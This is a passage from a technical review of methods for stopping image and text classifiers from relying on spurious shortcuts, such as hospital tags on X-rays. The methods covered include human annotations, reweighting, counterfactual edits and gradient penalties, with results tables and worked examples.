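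Neither can be checked without knowing what the shortcut is. The second is very demanding, and it fails in the example of the thousand X-rays, where the tag provides information that the lung sign doesn't. Ignoring the tag would reduce accuracy on data like the training set, so the rule for setting the penalty would let the model keep using it.

The results are good when the assumptions hold. The researchers used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and added visual noise whose level depended on the bird's attributes, so that the noise helped predict the species. They tested each model with and without the noise.

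| Model | Accuracy, noise linked to species | Accuracy, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the image | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Concepts first, image for the remaining error | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Concepts and image with EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

A more realistic experiment, on chest X-rays, violated the second assumption. The task was to detect fluid in the lungs, and the concepts came from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, a related condition. The researchers resampled the training data so that the patient's sex had a 0.65 correlation with the diagnosis. Every model did much worse when they reversed that correlation in the test data, although the one with the EYE penalty held up better than the alternatives. The paper recommends that experts examine what the model has learned beyond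 the concepts, because it can still learn a shortcut that adds information.

### Supplying a variable that the data lack

Sometimes a correlation is misleading because of something nobody recorded. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) give the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. It may work for the general population but fail at a clinic for former smokers, who are often underweight but have a high risk of heart disease. If the records showed who had smoked, developers could train the model to do well on smokers too. Without those records, a person who sees an underweight patient with heart disease can still guess that smoking was involved.

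Their method collects such guesses for the training examples. Annotators see both the input $x$ and its outcome $y$ and describe in their own words what else might explain the outcome. A program turns each description $c$ into a vector so that similar explanations lie close together. Training then looks for the parameters that do best on the worst sizeable part of the population:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c) \sim Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid x, c\big]\Big]$$

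$Q$ ranges over subpopulations that differ in their inputs and explanations and make up at least a chosen share of the training data. The subpopulations are not allowed to depend directly on the outcome, because the worst one would then consist of the examples that the model gets wrong. The finished model uses only $x$, so nobody has to annotate new cases. But annotators have to see the outcomes during training. In a simulation, the method gave no benefit when the added variable was drawn without using the outcomes.

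Srivastava and colleagues first tried this with 4,000 images of handwritten digits. They rotated some and covered part of others, then asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, what had happened to each image. A worker who saw what looked like a 9 with the label 6 might write that it was rotated. On a test set of upside-down digits, accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 48% with the workers' descriptions and 52% with the true transformations. It fell to 42% when the researchers shuffled the descriptions, which shows that the gain depended on what the workers wrote.

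The second test used records of police stops in New York to predict which stops led to an arrest. Four fifths of the training stops were in Manhattan and the rest in Brooklyn, and all the test stops were in Brooklyn. Workers read a description of each stop and its result, and suggested which factors had led to that result. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%.

It is less clear here whether the workers supplied anything new. The researchers tested whether the workers' words helped a model identify the borough, the variable missing from the data. The model was correct 61.3% of the time with the recorded features alone and 64.8% of the time when it also had the words. But it reached 65.9% when it had the arrest outcome instead of the words, and the workers had seen that outcome before they wrote anything. Their words may therefore have helped mainly because they reflected the outcome.

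### Turning one judgement into many masks

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) reduces the work of making masks by asking people about patterns instead of individual images. It starts with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each of 232 of these classes, it selects the five internal features that matter most to the network's prediction. Each feature responds to some visual pattern, and a heatmap called a neural activation map shows where the pattern appears in an image.

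Mechanical Turk workers saw the highlighted pattern beside a description of the class and decided whether it was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers counted the pattern as spurious for that class if most workers chose a separate object or the background, which happened for 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and feature. The activation map can then mark the same pattern in other images of the class, so one judgment can replace many hand-drawn masks. In a follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), workers also checked whether the maps highlighted the same attribute across images.

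*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) covered the remaining 768 classes and found another 468 spurious pairs among 3,840. Its 137 workers each completed about 140 tasks at 10 cents per task. This provided five opinions per pair for roughly $1,900 in total, which is very cheap for a dataset of this size.

The method is inexpensive, but annotators judge only whether a pattern is part of the object. That is easier than judging whether the pattern should matter, and the answers can differ, as when the surroundings are a legitimate clue to what an object is. The method also considers only patterns that the chosen network already uses, and only five per class. *Salient ImageNet* adds that the method may miss signals such as gender or race, which a heatmap can't isolate.

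Another way to save effort is to ask for corrections only where a model has gone wrong. In explanatory interactive learning, the model predicts the label of an example and shows the features behind its prediction. A person corrects the label, the reasons or both, developers update the model with the correction, and the cycle repeats. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods of this kind for building new models and debugging existing ones. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes two early systems: EluciDebug, where users change the weights of features, and CAIPI, where they can also respond when the model gives a right answer for the wrong reasons.

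The loop can miss a model's mistakes if the program chooses the examples. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, show that a program unaware of these mistakes may select cases that the model handles unusually well, which gives the user too favourable a picture of the model. They propose that the user choose the examples instead, guided by a summary of the model's overall behaviour.

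### Rules that a language model applies

Koebler and colleagues ask the expert for even less: a short description of each class. A large vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, then applies the description to individual images. The model under correction is a small image classifier, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and produce confident predictions.
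2. Compute which pixels raised the score of the predicted class, and group them into clusters by position.
3. Give the vision-language model the image, the clusters and the expert's description, and ask whether each cluster covers something relevant.
4. Turn the irrelevant clusters into an annotation mask and retrain the classifier with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

One test used 1,000 knee X-rays, with a letter tag added to half of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The first step worked as intended, since 56% of the images it selected had a tag, compared with 25% in a random sample. When OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the descriptions, 87% of the clusters marked as irrelevant contained part of a tag, and worst-group accuracy rose by 16 percentage points. With the newer GPT-5, the figures were 100% and 20 points. With the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini, only 42% of the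 marked clusters contained part of a tag, but worst-group accuracy still rose by 9 points. The cluster percentages don't count tags that the models overlooked.

The knee masks were conservative. GPT-4o could not judge which parts of a knee matter for arthritis, so it rejected only the tag. In a second test, on photographs of skin lesions, coloured bandages appeared on half of the benign cases but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. The description made clear that only the lesion mattered, and GPT-4o also rejected clusters without a bandage. This could remove shadows or reflections that no one had mentioned. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that some experts recognise a condition by intuition and would struggle to write such a description.

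*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) finds shortcuts in text classifiers without an expert. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, the program has GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, has a second language model check the rewrites, and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

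The last step matters because a strong correlation in the data doesn't show that a model uses it. The program selected ten patterns in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The older language model BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when it appeared. Using the confirmed patterns to retrain BERT raised its accuracy on the challenge set HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

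They also tested the program on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, where the groups combine the label with one of eight identities that a comment may mention. Six of the program's ten patterns contained words for these identities, and together they covered all but "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's final layer on groups defined by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. But the benefit depends on the correction method. With a different method, groups from a simple list of words that predict toxicity did better than the program's groups (69.3% against 66.0%).

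The program is less convincing when it classifies patterns as relevant or spurious. One of the ten patterns it treated as spurious on CivilComments was derogatory language, which is surely part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava also describe negation and word overlap as logically independent of whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, whereas Joshi and colleagues estimated that both are often necessary for the label. These examples suggest that an expert should review the patterns, which would take only a few minutes for ten short descriptions.

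### Whether experts can see the problem

Annotators may disagree even about a factor they can see. Koebler and colleagues asked 18 people to pick out the irrelevant clusters, and the participants agreed with GPT-4o in 88% of cases. They were data scientists familiar with medical imaging, so this is weak evidence of how often two radiologists would agree on a mask. *Salient ImageNet* settles disagreements by majority, so a three-to-two vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of their accepted rewritings and found that six had changed the right answer.

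Explanations can also be hard for experts to use because they don't divide the input as an expert would. A surgeon thinks about the liver and the gallbladder, while many explanations assign importance to single pixels. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measures how well automatic ways of grouping pixels, words or moments in time match the units experts use in six tasks. On images with marked organs or other structures, each group's score is the area it shares with the best-matching structure, divided by the total area the two cover. The final score averages this over the image, and 1 is a perfect match.

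The best method scored 0.34 on chest X-rays. On images from gallbladder surgery, treating the entire picture as one group scored highest, at 0.46, ahead of a modern segmentation model at 0.36. This is partly because the whole picture scores well whenever one structure fills a large part of it, but the methods still performed poorly. The benchmark mostly tests how well methods group features, not the importance scores that an explanation would assign to them, and the chest structures came from another model instead of a radiologist's annotations.

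Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a model can reveal spurious correlations. They planted artefacts in image datasets, trained models that demonstrably relied on them, and examined three kinds of explanation: scores for parts of the input, measures of how much a model uses a given concept, and rankings of the training examples that influenced a prediction. None was effective when the user didn't know what the artefact was, and a blurred background was especially hard to detect. Scores for parts of the input also raised false alarms about models that did not use the artefact.

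*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. Both papers compare explanations from a model that relies on an artefact with those from one that doesn't. A hospital with a single model has no clean version to compare it with, so even a positive result may not carry over.

This is a serious problem for lists of features to ignore, hand-drawn masks and the correction loop, because all three depend on someone noticing the shortcut. It matters less when experts describe what the model should use. A dermatologist who says that only the lesion is relevant also rules out a blurred background, even without noticing the blur, but doesn't rule out blur on the lesion itself.

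## Changing the data so that the factor no longer predicts the outcome

A model learns to use a hospital's tag because the tag predicts disease in its training images. Once an expert has flagged the tag, a team can decorrelate the two by changing the training data so that the tag no longer predicts disease, then train the model as usual. Decorrelation can involve selecting or weighting existing examples, editing them, or generating new ones.

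### Subsampling and reweighting

The thousand X-rays in the running example fall into four cells: 450 sick patients with the tag, 50 sick patients without it, 50 healthy patients with it and 450 healthy patients without it. Balanced subsampling reduces every cell to the size of the smallest. The team keeps the two cells of 50 and draws 50 images at random from each of the other two, which leaves 200 images. Half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones now have the tag, so its contribution to the log-odds falls from 2.20 to 0. The lung sign still appears in about 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so its contribution stays at 1.39.

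The cost is 800 discarded images. Reweighting keeps them all and multiplies each image's loss by

$$w(y, z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)},$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $z$ says whether the tag is present. Sick patients make up half of all the images but 90% of the tagged ones, so a tagged sick patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. An untagged sick patient gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights for healthy patients mirror these, and each cell ends up with a total weight of 250.

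The weighted data are worth less than a thousand ordinary images, because 100 of them carry half the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times (5/9)^2 + 100 \times 5^2} = 360$$

An average over the weighted images is about as noisy as an average over 360 equally weighted ones, so in theory reweighting uses the data better than taking a subsample of 200.

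Reweighting may not work well with neural networks. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, cite earlier work suggesting that balanced subsampling gives more robust models. One likely reason is that a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly. When the loss on an image is close to zero, multiplying it by five still gives a loss close to zero, so the weights have little effect. Subsampling avoids this problem but discards much of the data when one group is small. In Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 training images, a balanced subsample would contain only 224.

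Neither method works when every sick patient has the tag and no healthy patient does, because two of the four cells are then empty. Subsampling would empty the other two as well, and reweighting can't help because there are no untagged sick patients to weight. This happens in practice, for instance in the COVID-19 datasets whose positive and negative images came from different sources.

### Nuisance randomisation

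Cells also end up with too few images when the flagged factor has many values. Contrast and positioning, for example, vary continuously, so sorting X-rays by them would leave most images alone in a cell. Puli and colleagues developed a method for these cases. They call the flagged factor a nuisance. In their X-ray experiment, the nuisance is a strip four pixels wide around the edge of each image. The strip doesn't show the lungs, so any correlation between it and pneumonia must come from how and where the image was made. An expert can specify such a factor once for a whole dataset.

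The method assumes that hospitals differ only in how the factor and the outcome go together. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the outcome from the flagged factor alone. This gives an estimate of $p(y \mid z)$ even if no two images have the same border. The weight for each image comes from a model that did not train on it, because a model that had memorised the image would give a misleading weight.
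2. Weight each image by $p(y)/p(y \mid z)$, as in the tag example. Alternatively, train a generative model to produce an image from a given outcome and border, draw outcomes and borders independently of each other, and generate an image for each combination.
3. Train the classifier on this randomised data, with a penalty on statistical dependence between the factor and what the classifier has extracted from the image. The classifier itself doesn't need the border as a separate input.

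The third step includes a penalty because balancing the data is not always enough. Suppose one kind of scanner brightens the whole image and the disease brightens the lung. Even when scanner and disease are unrelated in the training data, a bright lung is evidence of disease, so a classifier will use it. In a hospital where the bright scanner is used mostly on healthy patients, that classifier will misclassify many of them as sick. A classifier that compared the lung with the rest of the image would avoid this mistake because the scanner's effect would cancel out. Puli and colleagues give a mathematical version with two features, one equal to the outcome plus the factor and the other equal to the outcome minus the factor, each with some noise. Adding the two features cancels the factor, but balancing alone doesn't make a model use the sum. The tag example doesn't have this problem because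 the tag and the lung sign are separate.

Puli and colleagues tested the full method on data where the link between the factor and the outcome held for 90% of the training images and was reversed in the test images.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Weighted images | Generated images | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% | 68% | 75% (best possible without colour) |
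| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% | About chance | 90% (trained on balanced data) |
| Chest X-rays | 37% | 61% | 41% | Unknown |

Weighting helped in all three cases. But 61% is a modest score when guessing gives 50%, and the same model scored 75% on images like its training data. Part of the gap probably arises because a scanner alters the whole image, so the border reflects only some of the differences between hospitals. The researchers had also shrunk the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of what a radiologist would look at.

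Generated images worked well only for the digits. In the X-ray experiment, the classifier was right on 90% of generated images but only 41% of real test images, so what it had learned didn't carry over. Image generators have improved greatly since 2021, so this result may not reflect how well a current one would do. But better image quality doesn't solve the problem of empty cells. A generator trained without any untagged sick patients has to extrapolate to produce images of them, and the theory behind the method requires every combination of outcome and factor to be possible.

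### Two kinds of edit

Editing examples can fill an empty cell because the editor adds knowledge that the data lack. One kind of edit changes the flagged factor and keeps the label. For example, a technician paints the tag out of a sick patient's X-ray, and the image is still labeled sick. Another kind changes the core feature and the label together. In this case, the technician removes the shadow from the lung, relabels the image as healthy and leaves the tag in place. If the team makes one edited copy of each of the thousand X-rays, using either kind of edit, the originals and copies together make 2,000 images, with 500 in every cell. This is true even if the originals are 500 tagged sick patients and 500 untagged healthy ones.

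In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) note that edits that keep the label make a model less likely to react to changes that should make no difference, while edits that change the label train it to react to changes it would otherwise miss.

The two kinds of edit also break different correlations. Painting out the tag leaves every other trace of the hospital in place, and Zech and colleagues found such traces in most regions of an image. Changing the lung and the label breaks the link between the disease and everything the editor left alone, including traces nobody has noticed. This is an advantage because explanations are poor at revealing unknown shortcuts. But if the editor also leaves some core features alone, the edits will break their link to the disease too.

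The type of data determines which kind of edit is practical. Anyone can paint over a tag on a chest X-ray, but few people could add convincing signs of pneumonia to a healthy lung. Most readers can rewrite a favourable review as an unfavourable one.

### Rewriting reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had workers on Mechanical Turk revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One revision replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing". Another changed one of the worst scenes in a sports film to one of the wildest, and three stars to eight. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%, which left 2,440 pairs of reviews. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

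Nobody told the workers which words were spurious. In the original reviews, "romantic" tended to appear in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones. The workers had no reason to change such words when reversing a review's sentiment, so each word appeared in both the positive and negative versions. A simple linear model trained on both versions no longer used these words to predict sentiment.

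The researchers also compared models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. They tested both sets of models on film reviews and on text from other sources.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
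| Linear model, with revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, with revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The large gains on revised reviews are unsurprising, since the models had trained on the same kind of edit. The results from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence, because nobody had edited those texts. Adding revisions beat adding more originals in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model and these three sources. BERT lost 1.7 points on the original reviews, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

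Wang and Culotta (2021), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the workers with a program. It finds the words that determine a document's label, replaces each with an antonym and reverses the label. Ordinary classifiers were 10% to 37% less accurate on counterfactuals written by people, and adding the program's counterfactuals to the training data raised accuracy by 12% to 25%. The program skips documents that contain no such words, such as a review that only says the reviewer walked out after twenty minutes.

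The program also has to identify which words matter. Wang and Culotta's *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* describes a related method, which trains a classifier to separate genuine correlations from spurious ones like "Spielberg". The classifier needs few labelled examples, so an expert could label them fairly quickly.

### Where rewritten examples fall short

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers revise 1,666 sentence pairs from the SNLI training data, which produced a combined set of about 8,300 pairs, including the originals. The combined set reduced a known shortcut, predicting the label from the second sentence alone. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 60.2% of labels right after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on the combined set. Always choosing the most common label would give 34.7%. They did not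 test these models on sentence pairs from another source.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained separate RoBERTa models on the 8,300 pairs that included workers' revisions, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the roughly 1,700 original pairs that the workers had revised. Adding the revisions to the originals helped. But on MNLI, which draws on more varied texts, the model trained with revisions did no better than the one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

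The revised set was also less varied, which is almost inevitable when editors change as little as possible. It had about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues conclude that if an edit takes as long as writing a new example, paying for edits has no obvious value under current procedures. They still consider edited examples useful for testing models and suggest that experts might guide the editors towards particular shortcuts.

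Given this result, the gains on film reviews are a weak reason to expect gains elsewhere. The findings don't contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues studied a different task and the review experiments also controlled for the amount of training data.

Joshi and He trace the failures to the narrow range of edits. In their example, an editor turns a sentence about two children eating something into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" appears in both versions, so a model learns from this pair to use the verb and ignore the number. It may then miss the contradiction when another sentence mentions three children.

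The same would happen with X-rays. Suppose the disease has two signs, each four times as common among the sick, and the editors always change the first and leave the second. In the combined data, the second sign then appears equally often with both labels, as the tag does, and its contribution to the log-odds drops from 1.39 to 0. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that editing all the core features keeps the trained model from using the spurious ones, but that editing too few core features can give worse results than editing none.

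They then sorted the human edits of SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. The baseline was a model trained on the same number of unedited pairs.

| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word replacements | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs edited by inserting words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

Edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better, probably because they cover a wider range of changes. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the training set the same size.

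In SNLI, the edits helped only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. They also helped weaker models more. Using the edits raised BERT's score on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered the score of RoBERTa, which had seen more text before this training, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Current models have seen far more text than either, so they might benefit even less, though this extrapolates from only two models.

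Edits can also strengthen an existing spurious correlation. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and many workers apparently did so. Negation words were already associated with contradictions in SNLI, and the association was stronger in the edited data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, the model trained with edits was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the model trained without them. Huang and colleagues had found a similar drop in accuracy on an existing test set in which the second sentence of every pair ends with "and false is not true".

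If narrow edits are the cause, looser ones should work better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) steers a language model to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment, allowing larger changes as long as the result stays similar to the original. Training on these texts improved sentiment classification on both similar data and data from other sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. This supports Joshi and He's explanation, although sentiment is the task where minimal edits had already done well.

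### Pairs that differ only in the flagged factor

Changing the flagged factor to make a counterfactual pair does not endanger core features, because the editor leaves them all intact and keeps the label the same. A team could add these edited copies to the training data, but it would need many of them to outweigh the originals. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) instead uses a small set of pairs to correct the model during training.

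For each image in a pair, they compute a table $R$ of how much every internal feature adds to the score of every class. The two tables should match, so the method reduces the average distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i} \lVert R_i - R'_i \rVert_F$$

Here $I$ is a batch of pairs, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of the two tables. Training alternates between two updates:

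1. Adjust the parameters to bring the tables of each pair closer together. An additional term keeps images with different labels apart, since a model could otherwise match every pair by treating all images alike.
2. Adjust the parameters to reduce the ordinary loss. If too many pairs still receive two different predictions, make this adjustment small relative to the first one. Otherwise allow a larger one.

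Surner and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training set appears over water and every landbird over land. They made pairs by pasting the same bird onto both kinds of background. They also tested it on the celebrity faces, where hair colour is the label and gender is the flagged factor. There they used an image-editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, to change each person's apparent gender, instructing it to preserve identity and hair colour.

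| Number of pairs | Worst-group accuracy, birds | Worst-group accuracy, faces |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 37.9% | 47.8% |
| 40 | 83.9% | 67.5% |
| 124 | 86.3% | 66.8% |
| 388 | 86.9% | 73.2% |
| 1,208 | 87.0% | 74.7% |

One person could make forty pairs in an afternoon, so the result on birds is impressive. The best rival method scored 56.7%, but it relied on language descriptions and had no images of waterbirds on land, while the pairs included some. The test also suits the method unusually well because the Waterbirds images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the edited images look just like the test images. With ordinary photographs, someone would first have to separate each animal from its surroundings.

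Edits to the face images are messier. Changing a person's apparent gender often changes the hairstyle too and leaves small artefacts, so the two images differ in more than the flagged factor. With 1,208 pairs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.1 points across runs. Just Train Twice, which needs no pairs, reached 81.1%. The face dataset includes some blond men, so a method can learn from them by giving them extra weight. Pairs seem most useful when the data contain no such examples.

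How much flaws in synthetic images matter may depend on how a team uses the images. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) describes 20,892 synthetic examples for training models to match images with captions. Training on them improved performance on new data and also on the original test set, where some earlier counterfactual methods for text had lowered it. Using only the examples that people had judged correct made little difference. Surner and colleagues, however, found their method sensitive to pairs whose images differed in meaning, and they recommend selecting pairs carefully. This could be a serious obstacle for X-rays, because it might take a radiologist to notice that an edit meant to remove a hospital's signature had also altered the lung.

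### Balancing everything

The methods so far balance one factor or a few. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) consider trying to remove every spurious correlation from language data this way. Gardner and colleagues had proposed balancing each word so that no word predicts a label by itself. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this leaves some spurious correlations in place, and that balancing further eventually removes everything a model could learn from the data.

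They begin with four short reviews:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once in a positive and once in a negative review, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' criterion. A model could still memorise the two-word phrases instead of learning what "not" does. A model that memorised "very good" as positive would misjudge "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, but all the information about sentiment in these four reviews is in the pairs, so balancing them would leave nothing to learn. Likewise, if the longest document in a dataset has $n$ words and every combination of up to $n$ words is balanced, no signal is left.

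Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough signal, but they doubt that it would be desirable even if it exists. People usually feel happy when they receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume so. Such assumptions are spurious by a strict standard because they sometimes fail, but understanding language depends on them. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on more varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and let a model decline to answer when the text doesn't contain enough information. For example, they gave RoBERTa a sentence whose writer is greatly surprised that a film differed from expectations. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't indicate whether the surprise was pleasant.

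This is a strong argument against balancing every feature, but it hardly applies to an expert who flags a hospital's tag, because removing that one correlation leaves the lung sign as informative as before. The argument that balancing too little leaves other shortcuts is more relevant, since scanner contrast may still correlate with disease after a team balances the tag. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, such as an association between gender and profession, where they think it is right to stop a model from falling back on what is usual.

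## Penalising gradients and training on perturbations

A team that can't balance or edit its X-rays can instead change how the model trains. A gradient penalty adds to the training loss when small changes in the flagged factor would change the model's output. Perturbation training alters the flagged factor during training and penalises the model if its prediction is then wrong. Both can work even when every sick patient has the tag and no healthy patient does, a case in which reweighting fails. But both require someone to mark where the tag is, usually with an annotation mask.

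### The gradient penalty, term by term

Making one pixel of an X-ray slightly brighter slightly changes the predicted probability of disease. The ratio of the change in probability to the change in brightness is the slope of the prediction with respect to that pixel, and the input gradient consists of the slopes for all the pixels. (Ordinary training uses a different gradient, which measures how the loss responds to the model's parameters.) Large slopes at the tag's pixels mean the model is sensitive to the tag.

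Ross and colleagues add these slopes to the training loss:

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{regular}}$$

The "right answers" term is cross-entropy, a standard loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class.

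The "right reasons" term uses the expert's annotation mask, whose entry for pixel $d$ of image $n$ is $A_{nd}$. For every pixel marked irrelevant, the term squares the slope of the summed log-probabilities with respect to that pixel. An image without a mask adds nothing to the term, so a team can mask only some of its images. A mask of all ones would discourage sensitivity to every pixel, making the model smoother in general. The "regular" term is a common penalty that keeps the parameters small.

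Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients at relevant pixels instead of small ones at irrelevant pixels. They decided against it because even a good model should have small gradients at relevant pixels in clear-cut cases, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-back images, which usually have the same tags, so a model that relies on the tag does well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value overwhelmed the first term and left the model no more accurate than random guessing.

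### What the penalty does to the X-ray model

With two classes and a linear model, the penalty has a simple form. Let the log-odds of disease be $z = b + \sum_d w_d x_d$ and the probability of disease $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, and the slope of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$, so the two add up to $1-2p$. Since $z$ changes by $w_d$ for each unit of $x_d$, the penalty on a flagged feature $d$ is

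$$\lambda_1 (1-2p)^2\, w_d^2.$$

In the example of the thousand X-rays, let the tag and the lung sign each be +1 when present and −1 when absent. The most accurate predictor then has a weight of 2.20 on the tag and 1.39 on the sign. The table gives this predictor's penalty for the tag before multiplying by $\lambda_1$.

| Tag and lung sign | Images | Probability of the predicted class | $(1-2p)^2$ | Penalty |
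|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 740 | 97% | 0.89 | 4.3 |
| Conflict | 260 | 69% | 0.15 | 0.7 |

The penalty is weakest near the decision boundary, where $p$ is close to one half. The images where tag and sign conflict are closest to that boundary, and they are also the images where the tag changes the diagnosis. This hardly matters in a linear model, because the tag has a single weight for all images and the penalty on the 740 other images reduces it. A neural network can have a different slope for every image, so the weakness could matter more there. The formula also shows that a model can reduce its penalty by becoming less confident, without relying any less on the tag.

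Penalising the slope of $p$ itself would reverse the pattern, giving about 0.003 where tag and sign agree and 0.22 where they conflict. Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best, and that summing them over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

Reducing the tag's weight lowers the penalty but raises the first term of the loss. Ignoring the tag raises the average cross-entropy from 0.25 to 0.50, because the tag helps on these images. Keeping its full weight adds an average penalty of 3.4 when $\lambda_1$ is 1, so a large reduction is worthwhile. When $\lambda_1$ is 10, the weights that minimise the first two terms together are about 0.04 for the tag and 1.34 for the sign, which leaves the tag with almost no influence and the sign with nearly all of its original influence.

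### Toy colours, decoy digits and the number of masks

Ross and colleagues first tested the penalty on images of five by five pixels in four colours. Two rules separated the classes equally well: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers masked the corners, it switched to the other rule, although it used a mixture of both at intermediate settings.

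The switch required about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset. Ordinary training splits the data at random into small batches and updates the model after each, so most batches would contain only a few images with masks. When the researchers included images with masks in every batch, 50 masks were enough. That is a small job for an expert, though the irrelevant pixels in this dataset were always in the same four places.

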